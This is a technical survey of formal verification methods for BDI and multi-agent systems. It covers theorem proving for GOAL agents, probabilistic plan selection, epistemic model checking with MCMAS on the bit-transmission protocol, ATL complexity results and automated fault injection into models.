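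The plans also carry weaker guarantees than the formulas suggest. If no strategy works in every case the agent considers possible, ATLantis looks for one that works in a particular case. In the model, the other agent knows everything and actions have fixed results. The agent also makes a new plan after every perception, and a series of first steps from successful strategies may not form a successful strategy. In Léveillé's own run, one agent's fourth move is into the edge of the grid, so it stays where it was. Léveillé reports that the agents eventually reach the treasure, but a developer would still want to model check the generated program.

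### Proving a translation correct

The AIL version of GOAL came without a proof that it matched the language's published semantics. Doan, Yao and colleagues (2014), in *Verifying Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Programs*, supplied such proofs for two other languages, 3APL and Jason (a widely used version of AgentSpeak). They translated both into meta-APL, a language in which the programmer writes the reasoning cycle as rules alongside the agent's plans. They proved that, ignoring internal bookkeeping steps, each original program and its translation can match each other's external actions and observable beliefs, intentions, and goals or events.

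They then checked the translated programs with Maude, a tool that runs systems written as rewriting rules. The semantics of meta-APL took about 300 lines of Maude code. On a version of the rubbish robots with one robot written in Jason and the other in 3APL, Maude took 362 seconds, slower than SPIN but about ninety times as fast as AJPF. With the rubbish in fixed positions, Maude took 1.8 seconds and SPIN took 5.25. These ratios are rough because the machines and programs differed, but a checker can evidently handle several agent languages without simulating Java at every step.

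### GOAL in a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program in which a person writes a proof, with automated help, and a small trusted core checks every step. GOAL suits this approach because *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) presented the language together with rules for proving properties of its programs. Jensen's *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022) rebuilt a later version of that theory in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

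In Jensen's formalisation, an agent's state consists of a list of beliefs and a list of goals. The beliefs must be consistent, and every goal must be achievable and not yet believed. The agent believes whatever follows logically from its list of beliefs, unlike an agent in AJPF. The user describes actions with Hoare triples of the form {φ} *a* {ψ}, which means that if φ is true before action *a*, ψ is true afterwards.

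To prove that φ eventually leads to ψ, the user proves two things about the states where φ is true and ψ is not:

1. Whatever action comes next, either φ stays true or ψ becomes true.
2. At least one action always makes ψ true.

The framework assumes that every action is scheduled infinitely often, so the agent must eventually take the action in the second condition. Longer arguments chain such steps together. Jensen proved in Isabelle that this reduction is correct and that the proof rules for beliefs, goals and actions are sound.

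The example agent has five actions: go to a room, approach a block, pick it up, return to the drop zone and put it down. Jensen proved that, from its starting position, the agent eventually believes it has collected the block. The framework is about 2,400 lines long, and the example adds another 1,100, or 220 per action. Jensen found such proofs tedious to do by hand. The agent passes through only six situations on the way, so a model checker could verify the same property almost immediately.

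This framework does not cover systems with infinitely many states, although proof is in principle better suited to them. It handles only one agent and yes-or-no facts. Only the agent's own actions can change its beliefs, and each action has a fixed result, so the framework cannot model an unreliable radar or a valve that jams. The example is also a simplified version of the program. Jensen's *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* describes how to turn GOAL code into the agent logic, but the Isabelle work includes no proof that this conversion preserves the program's behaviour.

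### When AI writes the proofs

The usual objection to this kind of work was that it took too much effort. Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen, in *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming* (2021), accepted that proof assistants were mostly for specialists and worthwhile in relatively few cases. But they argued that agent programs should be easier to verify than ordinary software because they are short and high-level. The 1,100 lines for five actions give that argument little support.

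AI has since changed how practical it is to write proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that, in an early trial, Anthropic's coding agent completed many complex proof steps but needed an expert to guide it. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model can try again. Kleppmann predicted that this would transform the economics of formal verification and bring it into ordinary software development.

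A proof like Jensen's therefore probably does not have to take months of expert time. But the best-known uses of proof assistants, such as the cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems that Galois lists, are in conventional software, whose correctness can usually be stated without a theory of belief or a model of the physical world. For an agent, someone still has to decide what its actions do, which perceptions can arrive and whether the theorem is the right one. Jensen's theorem concludes that the agent *believes* it has collected the block, so the checker would accept the proof even if the gripper were empty.

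An attempt to prove BPICTL's axioms sound in Isabelle would have failed at the faulty temporal axiom. The impossibility of intentions, however, follows correctly from the axioms, so a proof assistant would accept it as a theorem and a person would have to notice the problem.

### Probabilities and the choice of plan

An engineer cannot use any of the methods described so far to decide which of two imperfect plans to try first. Archibald, Calder, Sevegnani and Xu address this question for the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), a BDI language that extends AgentSpeak with failure recovery, goals that persist until achieved, and concurrent intentions. Their *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* (2022) represents each agent state as a bigraph, a diagram that records which items lie inside others and which are linked. Beliefs, desires, intentions and the plan library occupy separate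 parts of the diagram. The unfinished steps of an intention are nested, and links connect related items, such as an event and the plans that respond to it.

Rewriting rules describe how the agent runs. Each rule replaces a matching part of the diagram with another. For example, a rule can replace an action that is ready to run with the beliefs that the action produces. The tool BigraphER applies the rules in every possible way to produce a transition system. The paper includes a proof that this encoding is faithful to CAN's semantics.

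An action with uncertain outcomes has one rule for each outcome, and the rules' weights determine the probabilities. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* (2023), by the same four researchers, leaves open which events, plans and intentions the agent selects. This produces a Markov decision process, a transition system in which some steps are the agent's choices and others are random. The model checkers PRISM and Storm can then calculate the choices that give the highest probability of success or the lowest expected cost.

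A small example with invented numbers illustrates the calculation. A spacecraft has two plans for correcting its orbit, and if one fails it can try the other. The main thruster works with probability 0.90, fails harmlessly with probability 0.04, and with probability 0.06 springs a leak that rules out any further burn. The spare works with probability 0.85 and otherwise fails harmlessly. The checker works backwards from the end. After a harmless failure of the main thruster, the chance of success is 0.85, and after a failure of the spare it is 0.90. This gives:

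- Main thruster first: 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.85 = 0.934
- Spare first: 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.985

The agent should start with the less reliable thruster, which cuts the risk of losing the manoeuvre from 6.6 to 1.5 per cent. Ranking the plans by their individual success rates would give the wrong order. The advantage comes entirely from the leak, since without it both orders would have a success probability of 0.985. The engineer therefore needs a good estimate of how often the leak occurs, but the frequency of a rare failure is hard to estimate from tests.

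The calculated strategy can also depend on anything in the model. If the model includes a hidden crack in the fuel line, the best strategy may use a different plan when the crack is there, even though the agent cannot detect it. The engineer must make sure each choice depends only on what the agent believes.

### Comparison with program model checking

| Method | What the user supplies | What it can establish | Main cost |
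|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF | The agent's program and a Java model of its surroundings | LTL properties of beliefs, goals, intentions and actions | Computing time, up to hours for small systems |
| BPICTL | A finite model with beliefs, preferences and intentions | Branching-time properties, including beliefs about beliefs | Building the model by hand |
| GOAL in Isabelle/HOL | Conditions before and after each action | Invariants and eventual outcomes for one agent | Writing the proof, 1,100 lines for five actions |
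| CAN in bigraphs | A CAN program with probabilities for its actions | Probabilities, expected costs and the best choice of plan | Estimating the probabilities and exploring the states |

AJPF is closest to the code because it executes the agent's own program. The CAN models come next, although an engineer whose agent is written in another language must first rewrite it in CAN. Jensen's proof concerns a logical description of a simplified program, and BPICTL is not connected to any program.

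The ranking changes early in a project, when there is no finished code to model faithfully. The most useful question may then be which plan to try first, and developers can use the CAN approach to answer it before anyone has written the flight software. Once the program exists, AJPF can check whether the programmer implemented that choice correctly. Proofs that take less work would matter most for systems too large for a model checker to search, but for BDI agents they would first require a framework with perceptions, several agents and actions that can fail.

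## Model checking what several agents know and can achieve

When one rescue robot radios another for help, it may need to find out whether the message got through. AJPF cannot check what one robot believes about another's beliefs. To study such questions, researchers usually leave out plans and intentions and model each agent as a small state machine with private information. Together, these machines form an interpreted system.

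### A sender, a receiver and an unreliable channel

An interpreted system has agents numbered 1 to *n* and an environment, which counts as agent 0. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, build it from these components:

- *L*ᵢ, the local states of agent *i*. A global state lists one local state for each agent and one for the environment.
- *Act*ᵢ, the actions of agent *i*.
- *P*ᵢ, the protocol, which gives the actions that agent *i* may take in each local state.
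- τᵢ, the transition function, which gives the next local state of agent *i* from its current one and the actions of all the agents, including the environment.
- *I*, the set of initial global states.
- *h*, the labelling, which gives the basic facts that are true in each global state.

At each step, every agent takes an action that its protocol allows, and then all the local states change together. The result is a transition system like the thruster's that also records what each agent can see.

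The standard example is the bit-transmission protocol, in which a sender has to deliver one bit to a receiver. The environment is the channel between them, which may drop messages but never alters them.

| | Sender (S) | Receiver (R) | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local state | The bit, and whether an acknowledgement has arrived | Empty, holding 0 or holding 1 | Its last action |
| Actions | Send 0, send 1, wait | Wait, acknowledge | Deliver both ways, forward only, back only or neither |
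| Protocol | Send the bit until an acknowledgement arrives, then wait | Wait while empty, then acknowledge at every step | Any action at any time |
| Transition function | Record an acknowledgement that the channel delivers | Store a bit that the channel delivers | Record the action just taken |
| Initial state | Either bit, no acknowledgement | Empty | Neither |

These local states combine in 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 ways, but runs reach only 18 of the combinations. Neither agent can see the channel's state, and leaving it out reduces the 18 to six. For bit 0 they are:

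- A0: the receiver is empty.
- B0: the receiver holds 0, but the sender has no acknowledgement.
- C0: the receiver holds 0 and the sender has an acknowledgement.

A1, B1 and C1 are the corresponding states for bit 1. A run goes from A to B to C, and it can stay in A or B for as long as the channel drops the relevant message. `bit0` is true in A0, B0 and C0, `bit1` is true in A1, B1 and C1, and `recack` is true in C0 and C1.

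The model checker MCMAS reads such systems in a language called ISPL (Interpreted Systems Programming Language), which has a section for each component. The sender looks like this:

```
Agent Sender
  Vars: bit : {b0, b1};  ack : boolean;  end Vars
  Actions = {send0, send1, wait};
  Protocol:
    ack=false and bit=b0 : {send0};
    ack=false and bit=b1 : {send1};
    ack=true : {wait};
  end Protocol
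  Evolution:
    ack=true if Receiver.Action=confirm and
      (Environment.Action=both or Environment.Action=back);
  end Evolution
end Agent
```

### What the sender knows

Agent *i* knows φ, written Kᵢ φ, if φ is true in every reachable global state in which *i* has the same local state as now. Adding this operator to CTL gives the logic CTLK.

In A0 the receiver holds nothing and cannot tell A0 from A1, where the bit is 1, so it does not know the bit. In B0 the receiver holds 0. The only other state in which it holds 0 is C0, where the bit is also 0, so the receiver knows the bit in B0 (K_R bit0 is true). The sender cannot tell B0 from A0, because in both it has bit 0 and no acknowledgement, so in B0 it does not know that the receiver knows the bit. The sender can tell C0 from every other state, so in C0 it does know this.

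Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2009), in *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, state the requirement as:

AG(recack → K_S(K_R bit0 ∨ K_R bit1))

MCMAS verifies that whenever the sender has an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit. This follows from the reasoning above, since `recack` is true only in C0 and C1. The formula would also be true if no acknowledgement ever arrived, so an engineer should also check `AF recack`. That check fails because the channel may drop every message. It succeeds with a fairness condition that restricts it to runs in which the channel delivers in both directions infinitely often.

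The sender's program stores a bit and a flag, its protocol tests only those, and nothing in it represents what the receiver knows. The analyst ascribes knowledge of this to the sender by comparing the reachable states. An AJPF belief, by contrast, depends only on the program's own data and may be false. Knowledge in an interpreted system is always true, because what an agent knows must hold in every state it cannot distinguish from the current one, including the current one itself. Like belief in Rao and Georgeff's logic, this knowledge includes every logical consequence of what the agent knows. If a proof establishes that an agent knows something, the agent's local state contains enough information to conclude it, but a programmer may still have to write the code that draws the conclusion.

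Ascribed knowledge also depends on the whole model. Suppose the receiver could acknowledge a bit it never received, one of the faults injected in the next section. The model could then reach a new state in which the sender has its acknowledgement but the receiver does not have the bit. The sender would no longer know that the receiver knows the bit, even though the sender's program had not changed.

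### Group and common knowledge

MCMAS has three operators for a group Γ:

- E_Γ φ: everyone in Γ knows φ.
- D_Γ φ: φ is distributed knowledge, which means that the members could work it out by pooling their information. If one robot knows that the leak is in valve 1 or valve 2, and another knows that it is not in valve 1, they have distributed knowledge that it is in valve 2.
- C_Γ φ: φ is common knowledge. Everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

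In the bit-transmission protocol, the agents climb only part of this ladder:

| State | R knows the bit | S knows that R knows it | R knows that S knows that R knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 or A1 | no | no | no |
| B0 or B1 | yes | no | no |
| C0 or C1 | yes | yes | no |

The last column fails because the receiver cannot tell C0 from B0, so it never learns whether its acknowledgement arrived. The sender could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then it would not know whether that message had arrived. Lomuscio and colleagues checked whether the bit becomes common knowledge once the sender has its acknowledgement. MCMAS returned false, consistent with the theorem that agents cannot gain common knowledge over a faulty channel.

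Common knowledge matters when agents must act at the same moment, and they can attain it if the model limits the failures. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) studies agents that exchange messages in rounds and must all decide on the same value in the same round, although up to *t* of them may crash. In FloodSet, a textbook protocol, each agent repeatedly broadcasts every value it has seen and decides on the lowest after *t* + 1 rounds. The working agents can decide as soon as they have common knowledge that some agent started with a particular value. MCK, another model checker for knowledge, found that with three agents and up to two crashes this happens after two rounds rather than three. The protocol was correct but slower than the agents' information allowed, and checking only temporal properties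 would not have revealed the delay. MCK can also generate the test for when to decide, by taking a condition about knowledge that the designer writes into the program and replacing it with an equivalent test on the agent's own variables.

### What a coalition can bring about

ATL, the logic from which ATLantis generates plans, replaces CTL's "on every run" and "on some run" with a coalition of agents:

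- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X φ: the agents in Γ can make φ true at the next step, whatever the others do.
- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩G φ: they can keep φ true forever.
- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩(φ U ψ): they can make ψ true eventually and keep φ true until then.

F has the same meaning as before, so ⟨⟨S, R⟩⟩F recack means that the sender and receiver can together guarantee that an acknowledgement eventually arrives. This is false because the channel can always deliver nothing, which makes ⟨⟨channel⟩⟩G ¬recack true. With the channel in the coalition, ⟨⟨S, R, channel⟩⟩F recack is true.

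When an agent lacks information, whether it "can" achieve a goal depends on which strategies are allowed. Suppose a rover must close the live one of two relays at its first attempt but cannot see which one is live. If its strategy may depend on the whole global state, the rover "can" succeed, because one of its two actions works in each state. MCMAS uses this reading by default, but it establishes only that a lucky guess would work. A uniform strategy must choose the same action in all states that look alike to the agent. MCMAS has an option that requires uniform strategies. With this option, the formula for "the rover can succeed" is false if either relay may be live at the start, because no single action works in both cases.

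*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two further readings. Under objective semantics, a uniform strategy must succeed only from the actual state, so "close relay 1" counts as a solution whenever relay 1 happens to be live. Under subjective semantics, it must succeed from every state the coalition's members consider possible. An engineer programming the strategy into the rover needs the subjective reading.

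When an ATL formula is true, MCMAS can often return a witness, a part of the model that shows the strategy. Lomuscio and colleagues demonstrate this with an old Chinese story. A general races three horses against a king's three, each slower than the king's horse of the same class, and knows that the king will run his from fastest to slowest. In the witness, the general runs his slow horse first, then the fast one, then the middling one, and wins two of the three races.

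### Searching with sets of states

AJPF visits states one at a time. MCMAS handles whole sets of them, and represents each set by a Boolean formula that is true of exactly its members. In the bit-transmission protocol, let *b* be the bit, *a* whether the sender has an acknowledgement, *r* whether the receiver holds anything, and *v* the value it holds (0 while it is empty). The six reachable states are then:

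(¬*r* ∧ ¬*a* ∧ ¬*v*) ∨ (*r* ∧ (*v* ↔ *b*))

MCMAS stores such a formula as an ordered binary decision diagram (BDD), a flow chart that tests the variables in a fixed order and ends in "true" or "false". The diagram skips tests that don't affect the result and merges identical parts. With the order *r*, *b*, *v*, *a*, this formula needs six tests, compared with 15 in a full decision tree.

The savings grow with the system, but they depend on the order of the variables. Suppose the message has 20 bits and the diagram has to express that the receiver's copy matches the original. The diagram needs only 60 tests if each bit comes next to its copy, but 3,145,725 if all the original bits come before all the copies, because it then has to store the whole message. MCMAS offers four initial orders and can reorder the variables as it runs.

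MCMAS first computes the reachable states by starting with the initial states and adding their successors until no new ones appear. The resulting set is a fixed point, meaning that another round would leave it unchanged. MCMAS then evaluates the formula starting with its innermost subformulas, as in the labelling method described for BPICTL.

For Kᵢ φ, it takes the states where φ is false, adds every reachable state that agent *i* cannot tell apart from one of them, and returns the remaining reachable states. For common knowledge, it keeps adding states in this way for every member of the group until the set stops growing, then returns the rest. For example, suppose it checks whether S and R have common knowledge that the bit is 0. The search starts with A1, B1 and C1, where the bit is 1. The receiver cannot tell A1 from A0, so A0 joins the set. B0 then joins because the sender cannot tell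 it from A0, and C0 joins because the receiver cannot tell it from B0. The set now contains all six states, so S and R do not have common knowledge that the bit is 0 in any of them.

For ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩G φ, MCMAS starts with all states where φ is true and repeatedly removes any state where no joint action by the coalition is certain to keep the system in the remaining set. For "until", it starts with the goal states and repeatedly adds states from which the coalition can force the system into the set. This method does not work for uniform strategies, because the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in other states that look the same to it. MCMAS therefore fixes one action for each local state and checks the resulting model, if necessary for every combination of choices. An agent with two actions in each of 20 local states has 2²⁰, or about a million, uniform strategies.

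### State counts and running times

Lomuscio and colleagues compared MCMAS with MCK on the dining cryptographers protocol, in which a group of cryptographers finds out whether one of them paid for dinner without learning who. Each cryptographer tosses a coin, shows it to one neighbour, and announces whether the two coins in view match. A cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. The property to check was that a cryptographer who did not pay learns whether one of the others did, but not which.

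| Cryptographers | MCMAS | MCK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 s | 1.4 s |
| 10 | 0.09 s | 75 s |
| 20 | 0.7 s | 13 h 19 min |
| 30 | 1.5 s | over 24 h |
| 60 | 14 s | over 24 h |

With 60 cryptographers, the payer and the coins alone can combine in 61 × 2⁶⁰ ways, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, too many for any checker that visits states one by one. The comparison comes from MCMAS's developers and covers only one protocol. Unlike MCMAS, MCK does not support ATL, but it lets users choose how much an agent remembers: only its current observation, the observation and the time, or (in restricted cases) everything it has observed.

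The size of a model is a poor guide to how long MCMAS takes to check it. With the best of its four arrangements, MCMAS needed 13 minutes for a puzzle about 120 children, which takes 615 Boolean variables to encode. A puzzle about 25 prisoners took an hour and 41 minutes, though it has only 196 variables. With one arrangement, checking a race with 40 horses took less than a tenth as long as checking one with 35, because the larger model was more regular. In a more practical application, MCMAS took a few seconds to check what the parties to a software procurement contract knew about penalties, using a model with about a million reachable states. Lomuscio and colleagues report no difficulty with similar models of up to 10¹² states.

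Fault-tolerant protocols are much harder to check. Alpturer and colleagues needed 72 seconds to check FloodSet with five agents, any of which could crash. With six agents and up to two crashes, MCK exceeded their ten-minute limit. Some of the runs that timed out had not finished after two days in earlier tests. When each agent also counted the messages it received, even five agents were too many. Every agent sends a message to every other agent in each round, so the number of messages grows with the square of the number of agents, and each possible crash changes which messages arrive. Vehicles with redundant, communicating components have the same structure, so these figures are probably a better guide to checking them than the figures for the cryptographers.

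### What computers can decide

Checking an ATL formula takes time polynomial in the number of states if strategies can depend on the whole global state. Knowledge operators do not raise the complexity if agents remember only what is in their local states. But engineers write programs in languages such as ISPL, where *n* Boolean variables can describe 2ⁿ states. He and colleagues compare the difficulty of both kinds of input for a system with a given, finite number of agents:

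| ATL strategies | Input lists every state | Input is a compact program |
|---|---|---|
| May depend on the whole global state | Polynomial time | EXP-complete |
| Uniform, without memory | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP-complete |

Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if given instant answers to NP questions. The NP question here is whether some uniform strategy works. P^NEXP is the exponentially larger counterpart of Δ₂ᵖ. He and colleagues proved the P^NEXP entry in October 2026, correcting an earlier result that put the problem in the lower class NEXP. For both entries in the right-hand column, every algorithm needs exponential time on some inputs, even if P equals NP.

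No algorithm can answer every ATL question when agents have incomplete information and perfect recall, meaning that their choices can depend on everything they have observed since the start. Researchers had long cited unpublished work for this result until *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) gave a formal proof. The proof turns any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game in which the answer to an ATL question shows whether the machine runs forever. An algorithm that could answer every such question would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

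Most tools avoid the problem by considering only strategies without memory. The modeller can still give an agent limited memory by adding variables to its local state that record, say, its last three observations. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) also uses strategies without memory, in a version of ATL with probabilities. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that model checking with perfect recall is decidable when the agents form a hierarchy in which each sees at least as much as the one below.

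Another option is to assume that the agents see everything. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a checker of this kind for ATL\*, which allows any LTL formula after the coalition. The tool reads a subset of ISPL and uses BDDs. On runs of finite length, it handled a counter with over three million states in under an hour and a half, while a version that listed states individually took over 27 hours for fewer than 500,000. For infinite runs, the task was to check that each of six processes can ensure it never waits forever for a shared resource. The model has only 257 states, but an extension of MCMAS took almost 17 hours. ATL\*AS took 21 seconds, mainly because it builds smaller automata from the formula and solves the resulting game faster.

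They also modelled two defenders who protect five servers from an intruder and see warning signs only on the servers they have chosen to monitor. To keep the problem decidable, they gave the defenders perfect information but allowed stronger countermeasures only on servers that had aroused enough suspicion. The tool calculated that the defenders need a budget of between 10 and 14 units, depending on how they assess suspicion, to guarantee that a particular server ends up secure and stays so. However, the calculated strategy may choose among the permitted countermeasures using facts that the defenders have never observed, such as where the intruder is. Real defenders with the same countermeasures may therefore be unable to carry out a strategy that the tool finds, but if it finds none, they have none either, so the budgets are lower limits.

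## Adding faults to a model automatically

In the thruster example, representing a jammed valve took one extra state and two extra transitions. A real machine has dozens of parts that can each fail in several ways, and an engineer who adds every fault by hand can easily introduce errors into the description of normal behaviour. Aviation safety engineers met this problem early and used a program to edit the model instead. A compiler for multi-agent models later adopted the same approach.

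### Brakes with a failed part

Safety analysts have traditionally worked by hand from informal design documents, so their results depend heavily on individual skill. In *Model-Based Safety Analysis of Simulink Models Using SCADE Design Verifier*, Joshi and Heimdahl (2005) instead checked one formal model with and without faults. Their example, an aircraft's wheel brakes, came from ARP 4761, the aviation industry's safety assessment guidelines.

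The brakes have a normal hydraulic line, supplied by a green pump, and an alternate line with a blue pump and an accumulator that holds pressure in reserve. If pressure in the normal line drops, the system switches to the alternate line. A computer reads the pedals and prevents skidding. Joshi and Heimdahl modelled the system in Simulink, a graphical modelling tool, and imported the model into SCADE, which includes a model checker called Design Verifier.

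The guidelines require the probability of losing all wheel braking to be below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. Joshi and Heimdahl replaced this with an absolute requirement that at least one line has pressure above a threshold when the pilot presses all the pedals. Even the nominal model violated it, because the anti-skid function releases the brakes by design, but the requirement held after they excluded skidding.

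They then gave each valve two extra inputs, one for whether it is stuck and one for the position it is stuck in. A valve stuck open passes on whatever pressure comes in, and a valve stuck closed passes on none. They also modelled pump failures, a loss of power to the computer, and an inverted signal for selecting the alternate line. They added a counter for active faults so that they could check cases with exactly one. They changed the requirement after each counterexample that Design Verifier produced.

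| Counterexample | Change to the requirement |
|---|---|
| The brakes cannot respond in the same step as the fault | Allow time to respond |
| The fault jumps back and forth between the two lines, so the brakes never catch up | Assume no new fault during recovery |
| Detecting a fault on the normal line and switching takes another step | Allow one more step |
| While switching back, the system needs a step to find that a lasting fault is still there | Allow one more step for lasting faults |

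With these changes, Design Verifier proved that the brakes recover from any single modelled fault, within three steps if it is transient. All four changes were to the requirement, not the brakes. The extra steps are harmless only if a step is short compared with the time an aircraft has to stop. Joshi and Heimdahl dismissed the jumping fault as highly unlikely, but the original requirement already concerns events rarer than one in two million flights, so their judgement needs a probability estimate to support it.

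Two lasting faults are enough to make the system fail. Design Verifier immediately found a run in which one valve fails on each line. But every part of the alternate line can fail without affecting the brakes as long as the normal line works.

Adding the fault inputs by hand cluttered the diagram and obscured the normal design, so Joshi and Heimdahl recommended keeping the fault descriptions separate and merging them automatically. Bozzano and Villafiorita's FSAP/NuSMV-SA already did this for models written for the NuSMV model checker. The user picks failure modes from a library, and the tool adds them to the model and looks for the combinations of faults that cause a given failure. Joshi and Heimdahl criticised the 2003 version because it could change only a component's output, so it could not represent their stuck valves, and because it gave users little control over how long faults last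 or how they spread. Its developers later built xSAP. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues returned to aircraft brakes in *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, working with engineers from Boeing.

### What the compiler changes

These tools check only temporal properties, so they cannot express what one agent knows about another. Ezekiel and Lomuscio therefore wrote a compiler that adds faults to any MCMAS model written in ISPL. The user supplies the model, the name of an agent, one of that agent's variables and a failure mode. A variable with the values 0 and 1 has three possible failure modes.

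| Failure mode | Effect on the variable when the fault occurs |
|---|---|
| Inverted | 0 becomes 1, and 1 becomes 0 |
| Random | It takes either value |
| Stuck | It keeps its current value |

The compiler first adds a fault injector, an extra agent that decides when the fault occurs. With shorter names than in the original, it looks like this:

```
Agent FI
  Vars: fault : boolean;  injected : boolean;  end Vars
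  Actions = {inject, skip};
  Protocol:
    fault=true : {inject, skip};
    fault=false : {skip};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    injected=true if Action=inject;
    injected=false if Action=skip;
  end Evolution
end Agent
```

The Boolean variable `fault` keeps its initial value throughout a run. If it is false, the run has no faults. If it is true, the injector may inject a fault at any step, so the model includes runs with no faults, one fault or many. The variable `injected` records only whether the injector injected a fault in the latest step.

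The compiler then rewrites the agent's transition function. In the bit-transmission protocol, the receiver has a variable `rec` for whether it has received the bit and a variable `rbit` for the bit's value. To invert `rec`, the compiler adds a condition to the two existing rules and writes two new ones (the words in angle brackets stand for the longer original conditions):

```
rec=true and rbit=r0 if rec=false and <0 arrives> and FI.Action=skip;
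rec=true and rbit=r1 if rec=false and <1 arrives> and FI.Action=skip;
rec=true  if rec=false and FI.Action=inject;
rec=false if rec=true  and FI.Action=inject;
```

Finally, it defines the propositions `fault` and `injected` for use in formulas, and extends the initial states so that `fault` can start with either value. The normal behaviour is preserved in the runs where the injector always skips. This injector has three usable local states, so each added fault multiplies the number of states by up to three, and six faults multiply it by up to 729.

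The name "inverted" can refer to two different faults. In the paper's general rule, the fault writes the opposite value, but only when the original condition for changing the variable is met. Taken literally, this would make the receiver miss a bit that arrives, as if the channel had dropped it. The sender would try again, and its guarantee would still hold. The code for the example omits the original condition and flips the stored value at any step, so the receiver can acknowledge a bit that never arrived. An engineer therefore needs to read the generated rules as well as the name of the failure mode.

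*A methodology for automatic diagnosability analysis*, by Ezekiel and Lomuscio, describes a later version with more control over timing. The injector can act constantly, at random, from a random moment, until a random moment, or before or after a chosen action. Users can combine these options, for example to model a pump that works until the first burn and then fails for good. The later version also has more ways to alter a variable. One rule replaces a particular value with another whenever the agent would write the first. Another holds a variable at a particular value once it gets there. This can model a valve that works normally until it next closes and then never opens.

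Each fault *j* in this version has its own injector and four propositions:

- faultyⱼ: the fault can occur at some point in this run.
- injectedⱼ: the fault is occurring now.
- injectingⱼ: the fault can occur now.
- stoppedⱼ: the fault has occurred but can no longer do so.

Imperial College London's *Other Software* page has the compiler's source code and a model of a computer network with six faults, such as a node that stops sending.

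### Six questions about a faulty model

Ezekiel and Lomuscio's 2009 paper also gives six patterns for turning a requirement φ into questions about the faulty model.

| Name | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tolerance | AG φ | Does φ always hold, whatever faults occur? |
| Fault-free runs | AG(¬fault → φ) | Does φ always hold in runs where no fault can occur? |
| Fault-free moments | AG(¬injected → φ) | Does φ hold whenever no fault is occurring, even if one occurred earlier? |
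| After the first fault | ¬E(¬injected U (injected ∧ ¬AG φ)) | Does φ always hold from the first fault onwards? |
| Possible recovery | AG(injected → EF φ) | Whenever a fault occurs, can φ hold then or later? |
| Certain recovery | AG(injected → AF φ) | Whenever a fault occurs, is φ certain to hold then or later? |

(The names are added here for convenience.) Complete tolerance implies all the others, and certain recovery implies possible recovery. If complete tolerance fails, the other answers help locate the problem. If the requirement fails during a fault but holds at all fault-free moments, the fault does no lasting damage, and the engineer only has to protect the machine while the fault is present. If the requirement also fails at fault-free moments, the fault's effects continue after it ends.

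The recovery patterns are weaker than their names suggest, because φ only has to be true for one step. A brake that regains pressure for an instant and then loses it satisfies both patterns. The formula AG(stopped → AF AG φ) is closer to what an engineer usually means by recovery. It requires that once a fault can no longer occur, the system eventually reaches a point after which φ always holds. Ezekiel and Lomuscio presented their six formulas as examples and expected users to write others.

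### An acknowledgement for a bit that never arrived

Without faults, the protocol guarantees that once the sender has an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit:

φ = recack → K_S(K_R bit0 ∨ K_R bit1)

Ezekiel and Lomuscio injected the inversion fault into the receiver and used MCMAS to check φ with all six patterns. The requirement held in fault-free runs, and the other five formulas were false.

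A short run explains most of these results. The initial states do not fix `rbit`, so before anything arrives it contains a leftover value. Suppose the sender's bit is 1 and the leftover value is 0.

| Moment | What has just happened | Sender | Receiver | `injected` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | bit 1, no acknowledgement | `rbit` 0, `rec` false | false |
| 1 | The injector flips `rec` | bit 1, no acknowledgement | `rbit` 0, `rec` true | true |
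| 2 | The channel delivers the receiver's acknowledgement | bit 1, acknowledgement | `rbit` 0, `rec` true | false |

At moment 2, the receiver is in the same local state as if it had correctly received a 0, so it cannot rule out either value and does not know the bit. The sender has an acknowledgement, but it cannot know that the receiver knows the bit. φ is therefore false, and there is no complete tolerance.

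The requirement also fails at a fault-free moment, since `injected` is false at moment 2, one step after the damage. Moment 2 follows moment 1, so the requirement also fails after the first fault. Ezekiel and Lomuscio point out that φ is true at moment 1 only because no acknowledgement has arrived yet, so φ can still fail later.

The same detail affects the recovery patterns. At moment 1 a fault has just occurred and φ is true, so that moment satisfies both patterns even though nothing has recovered. To violate them, the injector has to act again once the sender has its acknowledgement. The sender never discards an acknowledgement, so its local state and its knowledge stay the same from then on. Since φ is false at that point, it remains false and recovery is impossible.

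An engineer can avoid the false success at moment 1 by stating the goal directly, for instance that `rec` is true and `rbit` matches the sender's bit. But this goal can be unreachable. In the run above, the sender stops transmitting after the acknowledgement arrives, so the receiver keeps the wrong value however often the injector flips `rec`.

### The one result reported as true

A comparison of two states shows that φ does not hold in a fault-free run under Ezekiel and Lomuscio's own definition of knowledge. They say that it does hold, because the protocol works as designed in such a run.

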